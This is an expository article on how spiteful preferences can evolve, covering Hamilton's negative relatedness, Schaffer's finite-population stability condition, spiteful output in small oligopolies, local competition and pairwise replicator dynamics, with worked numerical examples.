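# How spiteful preferences evolve in small populations and contests

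## What spite means and how its evolution is modelled

Spite, in ordinary speech, is a readiness to harm someone else even when doing so also harms oneself. It became a problem for evolutionary theory in 1970, when the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether selection could ever favour an animal that accepts an injury to inflict a larger one. Selection spreads traits whose bearers leave more descendants, so a trait that leads its bearer to harm itself in order to harm others looks like a handicap. Spite is harder to explain than altruism because a spiteful act has no obvious beneficiary. Altruists also reduce their own reproduction, but they help someone else, and if they help a relative who carries the same genes, the trait can spread through the relative's offspring.

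*Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* models how costly harm could emerge using a two-player game called the Prisoner's Delight. Each player stands to gain a benefit *b* from ordinary contact, and each may pay a cost *c* to wipe out the other's *b*. Whatever the other does, a player who pays ends up *c* worse off than one who doesn't. Game theorists call such an option strictly dominated, and in the standard models selection eliminates it. Yet *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports that spiteful acts, though rare in other animals, are surprisingly common in humans.

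### Two meanings of one word

Biologists define spite by its effects on reproduction. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out a classification that goes back to Hamilton. An act that raises the reproduction of both actor and recipient is mutual benefit. Selfishness benefits the actor at the recipient's expense, altruism does the reverse, and spite lowers the reproduction of both. Two rules for counting these costs and benefits matter a good deal for contests. They are measured over a whole lifetime, so a fight that leaves a male exhausted still counts as selfish if it wins him more offspring in the end. They are also absolute, so they depend on how many of his own offspring survive to adulthood, whether or not his neighbours had more.

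Economists define spite by motive. Suppose two players choose strategies *x* and *y*, and write π(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff of the one who plays *x*. Material payoff means whatever selection acts on, such as offspring, profit or a score, as opposed to what the player wants. The economist Ingela Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes a common way to write down what a player wants:

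*u*(*x*, *y*) = π(*x*, *y*) + α · π(*y*, *x*)

The player puts weight α, called the spite weight, on the other's material payoff. The player is selfish if α = 0, altruistic if α > 0 and spiteful if α < 0. A player with α = −½ will give up one unit of its own payoff whenever doing so reduces the rival's payoff by more than two units.

Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. Someone with a negative α may frighten off rivals and leave more children as a result. An economist would call that person spiteful, while a biologist would call the behaviour selfish. A bacterium has no wants in any ordinary sense, but biologists can still sensibly ask whether the harm it does to its neighbours is spite. Much of the disagreement about whether spite evolves comes from confusing the two definitions.

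Biologists can also disagree about which effects of a behaviour to count. Some animals may defend "super-territories", which are larger than they need and shut others out. A 1979 letter in *Nature*, *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, calls this behaviour spite in its title. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) reworked the territory model in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. They predicted the same territory size but concluded that the behaviour was selfish. The disagreement was over whether to count the actor's own gain from reduced competition.

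Whether a preference counts as spiteful can also depend on whether it is described in terms of material payoff or fitness. Economists mostly treat a player's material payoff as its evolutionary success, but *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) distinguishes the two. A material payoff is something like income or calories, while an individual's fitness is the expected number of individuals in the next period who acquire their trait from that individual. In the paper's model of small groups linked by migration, selection can favour preferences that put a negative weight on neighbours' material payoffs. Expressed in terms of fitness, these preferences involve no ill will. They combine self-interest with a concern for what one's own fitness would be if the rest of the group behaved the same way.

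### Why costly harm fails in a very large population

The basic tool for predicting behaviour in games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. Economists usually picture players reaching it by reasoning. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, applied game theory to creatures that do not reason. He thought it suited them better in one respect, because their payoffs can all be measured in reproductive success, whereas applying it to people requires putting money and injury on a single scale of value.

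His central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy: a strategy which, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can beat. Let *x* be the strategy of the residents and *y* that of a rare mutant. Then *x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every *y* different from *x*, one of these holds:

- π(*x*, *x*) > π(*y*, *x*), so that residents do better against residents than the mutant does; or
- π(*x*, *x*) = π(*y*, *x*) and π(*x*, *y*) > π(*y*, *y*), so that the mutant ties against residents, and residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

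The tie-break follows from the average payoffs. If mutants make up a share ε of the population and individuals meet at random, a resident earns (1 − ε)π(*x*, *x*) + επ(*x*, *y*) on average, and a mutant earns (1 − ε)π(*y*, *x*) + επ(*y*, *y*). When ε is tiny, meetings with mutants affect which type earns more only if the two types do equally well against residents.

Maynard Smith's own example, a contest of endurance, depends on the tie-break. Two animals display at each other over a prize worth *v*, the one that persists longer wins, and both bear the cost of the time until the loser quits. No fixed persistence time is stable, since a slightly longer one beats it, and very long ones cost more than the prize is worth. The stable strategy picks a time at random from an exponential distribution with mean *v*. Every fixed time earns zero on average against this strategy, so a fixed-time mutant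 does as well against residents as they do against each other. The randomising strategy then wins the tie-break because it does better against any fixed-time mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. On average the two animals' combined costs equal the full value of the prize, even though neither cares about the other's loss, so wasteful fighting is poor evidence of spite.

Both conditions imply that π(*x*, *x*) is at least as large as π(*y*, *x*) for every alternative *y*. This means that *x* is a best reply to itself, so a population that plays a stable strategy is in Nash equilibrium. Alger and Weibull (2018) observe in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that the behaviour of such a population is indistinguishable from that of one whose members deliberately maximise their own material payoff.

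A fishing example from Alger shows what this does to costly harm. Imagine a great many lakes with two fishers on each, paired at random. A fisher who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* earns

π(*x*, *y*) = (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*²

The more one fisher fishes, the less each unit of the other's effort brings in. The only stable effort is 4, at which each earns 16. This is more fishing than is best for the pair, and both would earn a little more at an effort of 3⅓. Each fisher therefore does the other some harm at the stable effort, but only as a side effect of earning as much as possible.

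If one fisher raises its effort slightly, to 4.5, its earnings fall to 15.75 and its neighbour's fall to 15. It now earns more than its neighbour, and would have the advantage if the neighbour were its only competitor. But selection depends on how its earnings compare with those of the whole population, and nearly all the other fishers are on other lakes, still earning 16. In a population of a million, the neighbour's loss of one unit lowers the average earnings of the others by only about a millionth of a unit, while the fisher itself has lost a quarter of a unit, so the trait becomes rarer.

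Patel and colleagues express the point through competition. If an act of harm makes life easier for the population at large, a well-mixed population of *N* individuals returns a share of only 1/*N* of that relief to the one who did the harm. As *N* grows the share goes to nothing and the cost stays where it was. (With only four fishers the same sum comes out the other way: the other three average 15.67, less than the aggressor's 15.75.)

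### Selection on actions and selection on preferences

In the models so far, each individual simply has a strategy. Alger doubts that this describes people well, because they meet so many kinds of situation that they would have had to evolve an automatic response to each. It seems more plausible that people understand the situation they are in and choose according to their preferences, in which case selection would act on those preferences.

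Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed this kind of model in 1992, and their method later became known as "indirect evolution". Each individual inherits a preference, such as a value of α. When individuals meet, they play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it, each doing the best it can by its own preference given what the other does. Selection then acts on the resulting material payoffs, not on how satisfied the individuals are, and preferences that bring higher payoffs spread. The approach assumes that behaviour settles down much faster than preferences change. Güth applied it to harm quite early, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), which considered people who retaliate after an injury they can no longer prevent. He argued that people who inherit an urge to retaliate can have more reproductive success than those who don't.

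Modelling preferences instead of actions does not by itself explain how spite evolves. A fisher with α = −½ might share one of the lakes with a selfish neighbour, who does not know the newcomer's preference and keeps fishing at an effort of 4. The spiteful fisher's best choice is then an effort of 4.5, which earns it 15.75 in a population that earns 16, so its preference dies out for the reason already given. Alger and colleagues list the conditions under which economists have shown that self-interest resists every such invader: the population is very large and homogeneous, individuals meet entirely at random, and they do not know each other's preferences but have statistically correct beliefs about what to expect. Apart from knife-edge cases, all of these conditions are necessary, so an explanation of spite must drop at least one of them.

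If the spite is no longer secret, the neighbour can respond to it, and the best response depends on the game. Actions are *strategic substitutes* if, when one player does more, the other's best reply is to do less. Fishing from a shared lake is an example. A selfish fisher's best reply to an effort of *y* is 5 − *y*/4, so when the neighbour's effort rises from 4 to 4.5, the fisher's best reply falls from 4 to about 3.9. Actions are *strategic complements* if, when one player does more, the other's best reply is also to do more. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs are an example, since lifting hard achieves little when the other end stays on the floor. The cross-derivative ∂²π/∂*x*∂*y* is negative for substitutes and positive for complements.

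The difference matters for spite because the harmful action differs between the two settings. On the lake, a fisher harms the neighbour by fishing more, and the neighbour's best reply is to fish less. On the stairs, a person harms their partner by lifting less, and the partner's best reply is to lift less too, which is bad for both. Helmut Bester and Güth later built a simple game in which one number determines which case applies, and much of the work on visible spite starts from it.

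### Four views

One view is that selection in a small or local pool of competitors rewards doing better than one's rivals, so costly harm can spread if it hurts them enough. A version of Mark Schaffer's stability condition for finite populations allows for this. Another view is that a spite weight acts as a commitment when rivals can see it, and benefits its holder because they give way. Some biologists object that harm that spreads for either reason is self-interested, since the actor or its offspring gain from it over a lifetime. Other critics hold that selection usually removes spite because it is beneficial only in narrow circumstances.

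## The view that small populations reward harming rivals

Overfishing to hurt a neighbour put a fisher ahead in a pool of four but not in a pool of a million. Hamilton and the economist Mark Schaffer each worked out the effect for pool sizes in between. Hamilton used genetics in papers from 1970 and 1971, and Schaffer used game theory in papers from 1988 and 1989. Both found that in a pool of *N*, a unit lost by a rival is worth 1/(*N* − 1) of a unit of one's own.

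### Hamilton's argument from relatedness

Biologists know Hamilton best for a rule about kin. Selection favours a costly act if *RB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *R* is how closely the two are related. *B* is negative for a harmful act, so harm can satisfy the rule only if *R* is negative too. That sounds impossible if relatedness means the share of genes that two animals have in common, which can't fall below zero. But a gene spreads by becoming more common relative to its alternatives, so what matters is whether the recipient is more or less likely than the population at large to carry it. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common formula for this:

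*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*)

Here *Q* is the probability that actor and recipient carry copies of the same gene, and *Q̄* is the corresponding probability for the population as a whole.

A good deal then depends on whether "the population as a whole" includes the actor. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* averages over pairs of different individuals, and on that reckoning a randomly chosen neighbour has a relatedness of zero. Hamilton's argument for small populations counts the actor in. Suppose *k* of the *N* individuals carry a gene for harming others, and the actor is one of them. Of the other *N* − 1 individuals, *k* − 1 carry it, so *Q* = (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). In the whole population, actor included, the proportion is *k*/*N*. Putting these into the formula gives

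*R* = [(*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *k*/*N*] / [1 − *k*/*N*] = −1/(*N* − 1)

The result is the same whether the gene is rare or common, because the number of carriers cancels out. Everyone else is slightly less likely than average to carry the gene, because the average includes the actor, who certainly carries it.

With this value in Hamilton's rule, an act that reduces the actor's offspring by *C* and another animal's by *D* spreads if *D* > (*N* − 1)*C*. Suppose four animals would each raise ten offspring, and one carries a gene for such an act. It gives up one offspring to destroy three of a neighbour's. The broods are now 9, 7, 10 and 10, so the carrier's share is 9 out of 36, still a quarter. If it destroys four, its share is 9 out of 35, and the gene has become more common although its bearer has fewer young. In a population of 100, destroying four would reduce the carrier's share from 1 per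 cent to about 0.9 per cent. The neighbour would have to lose more than 99 offspring for the gene to spread, but it has only ten.

Hamilton himself thought spite had little biological importance, as Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, point out. (Patel and colleagues, who call such harm selfish, measure relatedness without the actor.)

### Schaffer's condition

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, started from the definition of evolutionary stability and made no use of genes. Maynard Smith's definition considers a small fraction of mutants in an infinite population of residents. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, observes that in a finite population the smallest meaningful group of deviators is a single individual. The deviator and the incumbents then no longer face the same opponents,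 because the deviator meets only incumbents, while any incumbent may meet the deviator and be harmed by it.

Schaffer therefore counts a strategy as stable if a lone deviator earns no more than the incumbents do *while the deviator is among them*. The test for a Nash equilibrium instead compares the deviator's payoff with what it would have earned by conforming. The two tests can give different results, because a deviator may earn less than it would have by conforming and still finish ahead of the incumbents, or earn more and still finish behind them.

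Suppose first that all *N* agents meet in one contest. One of them plays *y* and the others play *x*. Write *d*(*y*) for the deviator's material payoff and *r*(*y*) for the payoff of each incumbent. Schaffer's condition is that, for every *y*,

*d*(*y*) ≤ *r*(*y*)

If *y* happens to equal *x*, everyone is doing the same thing and earns the same, so *d*(*x*) = *r*(*x*). The difference *d*(*y*) − *r*(*y*) is therefore zero at *y* = *x* and never rises above zero anywhere else, which is to say that *y* = *x* maximises it. Now imagine an agent that puts a spite weight of −1/(*N* − 1) on the material payoff of each of its *N* − 1 opponents. When they all play *x*, it will choose *y* to maximise

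*d*(*y*) − [1/(*N* − 1)] · (*N* − 1) · *r*(*y*) = *d*(*y*) − *r*(*y*)

This is the same expression, so a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense exactly when it is a best reply to itself among agents with that much spite. Leininger describes the agents as playing a "beat-the-average" game, in which each cares only about its relative payoff. He notes that such a game is always zero-sum, because one agent can rise above the average only if others fall below it.

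Usually only some of the pool meet at a time. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, writes out the condition for a pool of *N* divided into contests of *n*. The deviator has *n* − 1 opponents, and the remaining *N* − *n* agents are in other contests, where they earn what everyone earned before. Call that amount *e*. The condition becomes

*d*(*y*) ≤ [(*n* − 1) · *r*(*y*) + (*N* − *n*) · *e*] / (*N* − 1)

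If chance decides who meets whom, the right-hand side is also what any one incumbent can expect, because it meets the deviator with probability (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). The deviator has no influence on *e*, so that term makes no difference to which *y* does best. What *x* has to maximise is

*d*(*y*) − [(*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] · *r*(*y*)

There are *n* − 1 opponents and each earns *r*(*y*), so the weight on each is again −1/(*N* − 1). Contest size cancels out of this weight and determines only how many opponents the weight applies to. As *N* goes to infinity with *n* fixed, the weight goes to zero, which gives Maynard Smith's case.

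The table lists the weight for several pool sizes. Its last two columns apply the weight to the lakes, where two fishers drawn at random from the pool share each lake. The stable effort is 10 / [2.5 − 1/(2(*N* − 1))].

| Pool size *N* | Weight on each opponent's payoff | Loss to opponents that makes up for one unit given up | Stable effort on the lakes | What each fisher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
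| 2 | −1 | 1 | 5.00 | 12.50 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.44 | 14.81 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 4 | 4.21 | 15.51 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 9 | 4.09 | 15.81 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 99 | 4.01 | 15.98 |

By *N* = 10 both figures are already close to the 4 and 16 of an unlimited population.

Small pools can also sustain behaviour that no self-interested player would choose. In the Prisoner's Delight, suppose every player in the pool gives up *c* to destroy a partner's *b*, so each earns −*c*. If one player stops, it earns 0 because its partner still destroys its benefit, but the partner now keeps *b* and earns *b* − *c*. The other players, including the partner, then average *b*/(*N* − 1) − *c*. This is at least 0 when *b* ≥ (*N* − 1)*c*, so the player who stops does no better than the others on average. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, universal harm is stable in pools of up to six players, even though each loses 1 when all could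 have earned 5. At six, the player who stops ties with the others.

Schaffer showed that stable behaviour looks like that of rational agents with a spite weight of −1/(*N* − 1), but the derivation doesn't require anyone to feel spiteful.

The condition covers a single mutant, and Schaffer's full definition adds a requirement for more than one. The added requirement matters when a single mutant does exactly as well as everyone else, as happens with strategies that mix two actions at random. For contests between two players with two actions each, he showed that a stable mixture can resist any number of mutants if they are all of one type.

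### Three firms in one market

Schaffer applied the idea to economics, and a market with three firms shows the mechanism. Each firm chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus total output. If the other two firms produce 30 each, a firm producing *q* faces a price of 60 − *q* and earns the most at *q* = 30. So the Nash equilibrium is for each firm to produce 30, which gives a price of 30 and a profit of 900 per firm.

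Now one firm moves to 35 and the others stay where they are. The price falls to 25. The aggressor earns 875, which is 25 less than before, and its rivals earn 750, which is 150 less. It has made a mistake by the standards of profit maximisation and has opened up a lead of 125. (The largest lead available is 225. The aggressor gets it by producing 45, which leaves it with 675 and the others with 450.)

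If both rivals copy the successful firm, everyone produces 35 and somebody can get ahead by producing a little more than that. To find where this stops, let the incumbents produce *s* and the deviator *m*. Everyone sells at the same price, so the deviator's lead is the price times the difference in output:

(120 − 2*s* − *m*)(*m* − *s*)

The slope of this with respect to *m*, taken at *m* = *s*, is 120 − 3*s*. It is positive for any *s* below 40, so a firm that produces slightly more than its rivals earns more than they do until each firm produces 40. At that point total output is 120, and both price and profit are zero.

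When all three firms produce 40 and earn nothing, one of them can raise its profit by producing 20. The price rises to 20 and it earns 400, but its rivals, still producing 40, earn 800 each. Under a selection process that compares the three firms, the one that cut back ranks last. The lead of a firm producing *m* over its rivals is now (40 − *m*)(*m* − 40), or −(*m* − 40)², so any cut leaves it behind.

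Economists expect the price to equal the cost of production under perfect competition, where firms are so small that each treats the price as given. Three spiteful firms reach the same price because a price change affects all firms that produce the same amount equally, so it cancels when one firm's profit is compared with another's. A firm concerned only with its relative payoff therefore has no reason to hold back output to keep the price up, and behaves as though it had no influence on the price.

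The outcome softens when the pool includes firms in other markets. Ireland gives a formula for the mark-up, the share of the price that exceeds unit cost:

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = [1/(*nε*)] · [(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)]

Here *p* is the price, *c* is the unit cost, and *ε* measures how strongly demand reacts to price. The first factor is the ordinary Nash mark-up with *n* firms. The second corrects for spite and rises from 0 when *N* = *n* to 1 in an unlimited pool. With two of the three-firm markets above (*N* = 6), the stable output is 33⅓ per firm and the price is 20. With ten, the stable output falls to about 30.5 per firm, close to the Nash output.

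Harming one's rivals can mean doing less of an activity as well as more. In *Economic Darwinism*, Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006) find that finite-population stability leads to even more activity than Nash equilibrium does when activity hurts others, as output does here, and to even less when it helps them.

*Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) gives an extreme example. A team's result depends on whoever works least, and each member earns twice the lowest effort minus its own effort. Any common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, since working harder alone is wasted and working less lowers everyone's earnings. But if all members put in 5 and earn 5, and one then drops to 4, it earns 4 while the others earn only 3. Because the member who works less earns more than the others, the only evolutionarily stable effort is zero.

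### Why profit-maximisers need not be the best survivors

Economists have long defended the assumption that firms maximise profit with an evolutionary argument associated above all with Milton Friedman. According to this argument, markets weed out firms that do badly, so the survivors behave much as if they had maximised their profits, even if their managers calculate nothing. Schaffer (1989) replied in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that this is not generally true when firms have market power, meaning that one firm's decisions affect what the others can earn.

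In the three-firm market, the firm producing 35 has a lower chance of survival than it would have at 30, but it has reduced its rivals' chances by more. If investors pull their money out of the weakest firm each year, they will pull it out of one of the two that stayed at the Nash output. Friedman's argument depends on the most profitable firm being the one whose behaviour is most profitable. This condition can fail when firms can hurt each other, but Schaffer's objection has no force when each firm is too small to move the price.

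Schaffer's condition for survival ranks firms against each other, so the best firm in a ruined industry still ranks first. Ireland illustrates the problem with two markets of two firms each. A firm in the first market deviates and loses 1, while its direct rival loses 10. The two firms in the other market earn 2 each. The other three firms average −2, so the deviator has beaten their average and its strategy should spread, though it is hard to see why two profitable firms would copy a bankrupt one.

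Ireland's remedy is to allow only deviations that don't leave the deviator with a loss, which considerably changes the outcome in markets. Suppose that each of the three firms also has a fixed cost of 400. They each earn 500 at the Nash output and would each lose 400 at Schaffer's stable output of 40. With the restriction, output stops rising at about 36.3, where the firms exactly break even. An absolute requirement for survival limits how far spite can go, but in this case it doesn't restore any of the Nash profits.

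Ireland also questions what *N* should count. If firms pick up strategies by watching others, the relevant pool consists of the firms whose results they watch and regard as comparable, which may not be all the firms that exist. A firm that measures itself only against its two direct competitors is in a pool of three, however many similar firms operate in other cities. The weight −1/(*N* − 1) is therefore only as well justified as the choice of *N*, which is often hard to defend outside a laboratory or a closed population.

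### When stability and Nash equilibrium coincide

An aggressor that produces *t* units more than the Nash output of 30 lowers its own profit by *t*² and each rival's by 30*t*. For a tenth of a unit, those losses are 0.01 and 3. In general, a firm's profit barely changes when it moves slightly away from its Nash output, because that output maximizes its profit given what its rivals produce. Its rivals' profits, however, fall steeply as its output rises.

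This is why enlarging the pool never removes spite. With *N* firms in markets of three, the deviation puts the aggressor ahead of the average whenever *t* is less than 60/(*N* − 1). Even with 600 firms, an increase of a tenth of a unit still does so. The stable output approaches 30 as the pool grows but doesn't reach it in any finite pool.

Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, give a necessary condition for Nash and evolutionary equilibria to coincide in games that the whole population plays together. If players choose from a continuous range, payoffs are smooth, and the Nash equilibrium is isolated and inside the range, the two can coincide only if a small change by one player at the equilibrium has no first-order effect on the others' payoffs. Markets in which firms choose quantities never meet this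 condition. Ania calls the coincidence of the two equilibria "the exception rather than the rule" and identifies two classes of games where it holds.

Constant-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total, are one case where maximising relative payoff is the same as maximising one's own payoff. Whatever a deviator loses, its opponents gain, so it cannot lower its own payoff and its opponents' total payoff at once. If a player in a zero-sum game receives *u*, its *N* − 1 opponents receive −*u* between them. Its payoff minus their average is therefore *u* + *u*/(*N* − 1), or *u* multiplied by *N*/(*N* − 1). Because that multiplier is a positive constant, whatever maximises *u* also maximises relative payoff.

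In the other class, every change of strategy affects the player who makes it more than it affects anyone else, a property Ania calls weak payoff externalities. The two-player Prisoner's Delight belongs here if *c* > *b*. A player who loses 1 by deviating from a Nash equilibrium lowers no opponent's payoff by as much, and so falls behind. A player who gains 1 by deviating raises no opponent's payoff by as much and comes out ahead, so a strategy that leaves such a gain open can't be stable.

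Guse and colleagues loosen both conditions. Payoffs need not add up to a fixed total, as long as one player's gain is never also a gain for the opponents. Only deviations that are profitable when everyone else plays the same strategy have to meet a condition, and each can meet either one.

The looser version covers a market that Ania's two classes leave out, in which firms set prices, all customers buy from the cheapest firm, and every unit costs the same to make. If all firms charge the same price above cost, one can profitably undercut the others, taking the whole market and leaving them with nothing. If they all charge the same price below cost, a firm that raises its price escapes its losses and shifts them to its rivals. Only a common price equal to cost is stable. Self-interest alone therefore drives the price to cost, and spite does not lower it further.

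When unit costs rise with output, Nash equilibria and the prices that meet Schaffer's condition coincide only partly. In Ania's example, two firms face a demand of 10 − *p*, producing *q* units costs *q*²/2, and each firm must serve everyone who comes to it. Any common price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium. At a common price of 2.5, each firm earns about 2.3. If one raises its price, it loses all its customers and earns nothing, while the other must serve the whole market below cost and loses about 9.4. At a common price of 4, each earns 7.5. If one cuts its price to 3.9, its profit falls to about 5.2 and its rival's falls to zero. Both prices are Nash equilibria because the deviator earns less than before, but both fail Schaffer's condition because the rival ends up with even less than the deviator. Only a price of 3⅓ meets the condition. A firm that undercuts it makes a loss,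 and if a firm raises its price, both firms earn zero, since its rival exactly breaks even serving the whole market.

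## Why local competition favours relative success even in large populations

The *N* in the weight −1/(*N* − 1) counts only the agents competing for the same places in the next generation. That number can stay small however large the population grows, so the weight need not shrink towards zero as it would if everyone in a large population competed together. A tree that shades out one of its three neighbours gains if seeds from the surviving trees nearby will fill the gap, even if the species has a billion members elsewhere. If seeds blow in from the whole forest, the offspring of more distant trees will mostly fill the gap, so the tree gains little.

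### The weight on a neighbour's payoff

Suppose a very large population lives in groups of *n*, and members of a group affect each other's material payoffs. A share λ of the competition for survival or reproduction takes place inside the group, and the rest is with the population at large. An agent's fitness is then its own payoff divided by the average payoff of its competitors:

*w* = π(own) / [λ · π(group) + (1 − λ) · π(population)]

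The group average includes the agent itself. If everyone earns the same amount π, each agent has a fitness of 1.

Now let one payoff change slightly. An extra unit for the agent adds 1 to the top of the fraction. It also adds λ/*n* to the bottom, because the agent is one of the *n* members of its group, so its fitness rises by (1 − λ/*n*)/π. An extra unit for another member adds only the λ/*n* at the bottom, which lowers the agent's fitness by (λ/*n*)/π. The effect on the population average is negligible in both cases. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the weight that selection puts on an unrelated group member's payoff:

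−(λ/*n*) / (1 − λ/*n*) = −λ/(*n* − λ)

If all competition is global (λ = 0), the weight is zero, as in Maynard Smith's unlimited population. If all of it is local (λ = 1), the weight is −1/(*n* − 1), which is Schaffer's result with the group in place of the whole pool. Between these limits, the weight is what Schaffer's formula gives for a pool of size *n*/λ. The weight therefore depends on *n* and λ, but not on the size of the population.

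For groups of four, the weights are as follows.

| Local share of competition λ | Weight on each neighbour's payoff | Loss to a neighbour that makes up for one unit given up | Pool with the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no loss is enough | unlimited |
| 0.25 | −0.067 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.5 | −0.143 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | −0.231 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.333 | 3 | 4 |

In the fishing example, the fisher that raised its effort to 4.5 earned 15.75, its neighbour earned 15, and fishers on the other lakes earned 16. The average on its own lake was 15.375, so if a share λ of competition is local, its average competitor earns 16 − 0.625λ. The fisher that raised its effort does better than that if λ is above 0.4, even with a million lakes. At λ = 0.5 the stable effort is about 4.3, and everyone earns about 15.3.

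### Relatedness measured against competitors

Biologists call the same quantity the scale of competition. In *Spite and the scale of competition*, Gardner and West (2004) used it to argue that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had thought. They also found that many earlier models in which spite evolved had implicitly assumed local competition.

Their route goes through relatedness. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, points out that competition between social partners lowers their relatedness, possibly below zero. This follows if the average *Q̄* in Hamilton's formula is taken over the actor's competitors. Suppose the other members of the group are unrelated to the actor, so that *Q* = 0 for each of them. The actor certainly carries its own gene, makes up 1/*n* of its group, and the group accounts for λ of the competition, so *Q̄*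 = λ/*n*. Then

*R* = (0 − λ/*n*) / (1 − λ/*n*) = −λ/(*n* − λ)

This is the weight derived above. It also explains why local competition is bad for altruism, because help given to a neighbour strengthens a competitor.

Experiments on bacteria support the general prediction. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) found that spiteful genotypes did better when competition was local. These genotypes also did better at intermediate relatedness than at high relatedness, presumably because a cell surrounded by its own kind has few rivals to harm. These experiments do not test the exact weight −λ/(*n* − λ), however. Bacterial spite typically works through toxins to which the producer's own strain is immune, so it harms non-relatives, whereas the formula describes harm to anyone nearby. Complete localisation is also hard to achieve.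 *Spite versus Cheats* describes competitions in single shaken tubes where λ was still below 1, because bacteria growing on the walls created some spatial structure.

### Comparison one pair at a time

The weight says which strategies are stable, but it leaves out how a population would move towards them. The usual model of that movement is the replicator equation. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the payoff to *i* when it meets *j*, then

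d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here πᵢ is the average payoff to users of strategy *i* against the whole population, and π̄ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows if its users earn more than π̄.

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed what gets compared. Two individuals from an infinite population meet and play, and the one that did worse *in that meeting* may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the difference. The equation becomes

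d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *x*ⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ − *a*ⱼᵢ)

The payoff matrix *A* is now replaced by *A* minus its transpose. The transpose swaps the rows and columns of *A*, so it lists the opponent's payoffs. Selection therefore rewards only the difference between the two players' payoffs.

Individuals may also compare a mixture, with weight β on the result of the current meeting and 1 − β on their type's average earnings. The population then follows the ordinary replicator equation for the matrix *A* − β*A*ᵀ. Morgan and Steiglitz's β is therefore a spite weight with the sign reversed (α = −β). For pairs, β equals λ/(2 − λ) in the earlier notation.

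Their example is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth *V*. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks fight at a cost *C*. With *V* = 1 and *C* = 2, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **hawk** | −½ | 1 |
| **dove** | 0 | ½ |

Under the ordinary equation, hawks do better than doves while they are rare and worse once they are common, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves. With β = 0.2, subtracting a fifth of the opponent's payoff from a player's own gives a hawk −0.4 against a hawk and 1 against a dove, and gives a dove −0.2 against a hawk and 0.4 against a dove. If a fraction *h* are hawks, the two types do equally well when 1 − 1.4*h* = 0.4 − 0.6*h*, so *h* = 0.75.

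At that point hawks earn an average material payoff of −⅛ and doves earn +⅛. Hawks still keep their share of the population because a dove that loses the resource to a hawk compares itself with that hawk. When β is ⅓ or higher, doves disappear and everyone earns −½. A β of ⅓ corresponds to pairs in which half of the competition is local.

Morgan and Steiglitz checked the prediction in simulations of 1,000 individuals with *V* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.6. Starting from anywhere between 100 and 900 hawks, the population converged on 667 hawks at β = 0, 815 at β = 0.1, and 1,000 at both β = 0.2 and β = 0.4. They expected β to be small in nature, where success against the wider population also counts. For small β the share of hawks is about (*V*/*C*)(1 + 2β), so the effect is modest but present at any β above zero.

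*Local Replicator Dynamics* (Hilbe, 2011) extends the comparison from pairs to random groups of *n*, again in an infinite population. Each member plays everyone else in the group, and one member may then copy another. The matrix becomes *A* − (*A* + *A*ᵀ)/*n*, which is *A* − *A*ᵀ/(*n* − 1) multiplied by a positive constant. Groups of two give Morgan and Steiglitz's case of β = 1. Hilbe also showed that, under weak selection, a game in a finite population of *n* has the same evolutionary outcome as this modified game in an infinite one.

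In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up some payoff to give its partner a larger benefit, and the two may meet again. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It can usually resist players who never cooperate if the game goes on for long enough, but it can fail to do so in small groups. Hilbe considers a game in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, with a two-thirds chance of another round. His condition implies that tit for tat then resists permanent defectors only in groups of four or more. A defector always finishes ahead of a tit-for-tat partner because it exploits the first move, and in a small enough group this lead outweighs the benefits it loses when its partner stops cooperating.

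In these models, the way individuals compare themselves fixes the degree of spite. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, tested which value of β selection favours by letting populations with different values compete. In all three of his games, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the first, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The population with β = 0 wins. In the second, these payoffs are 3, −2, 4 and −3, and the population with β = 1 wins.

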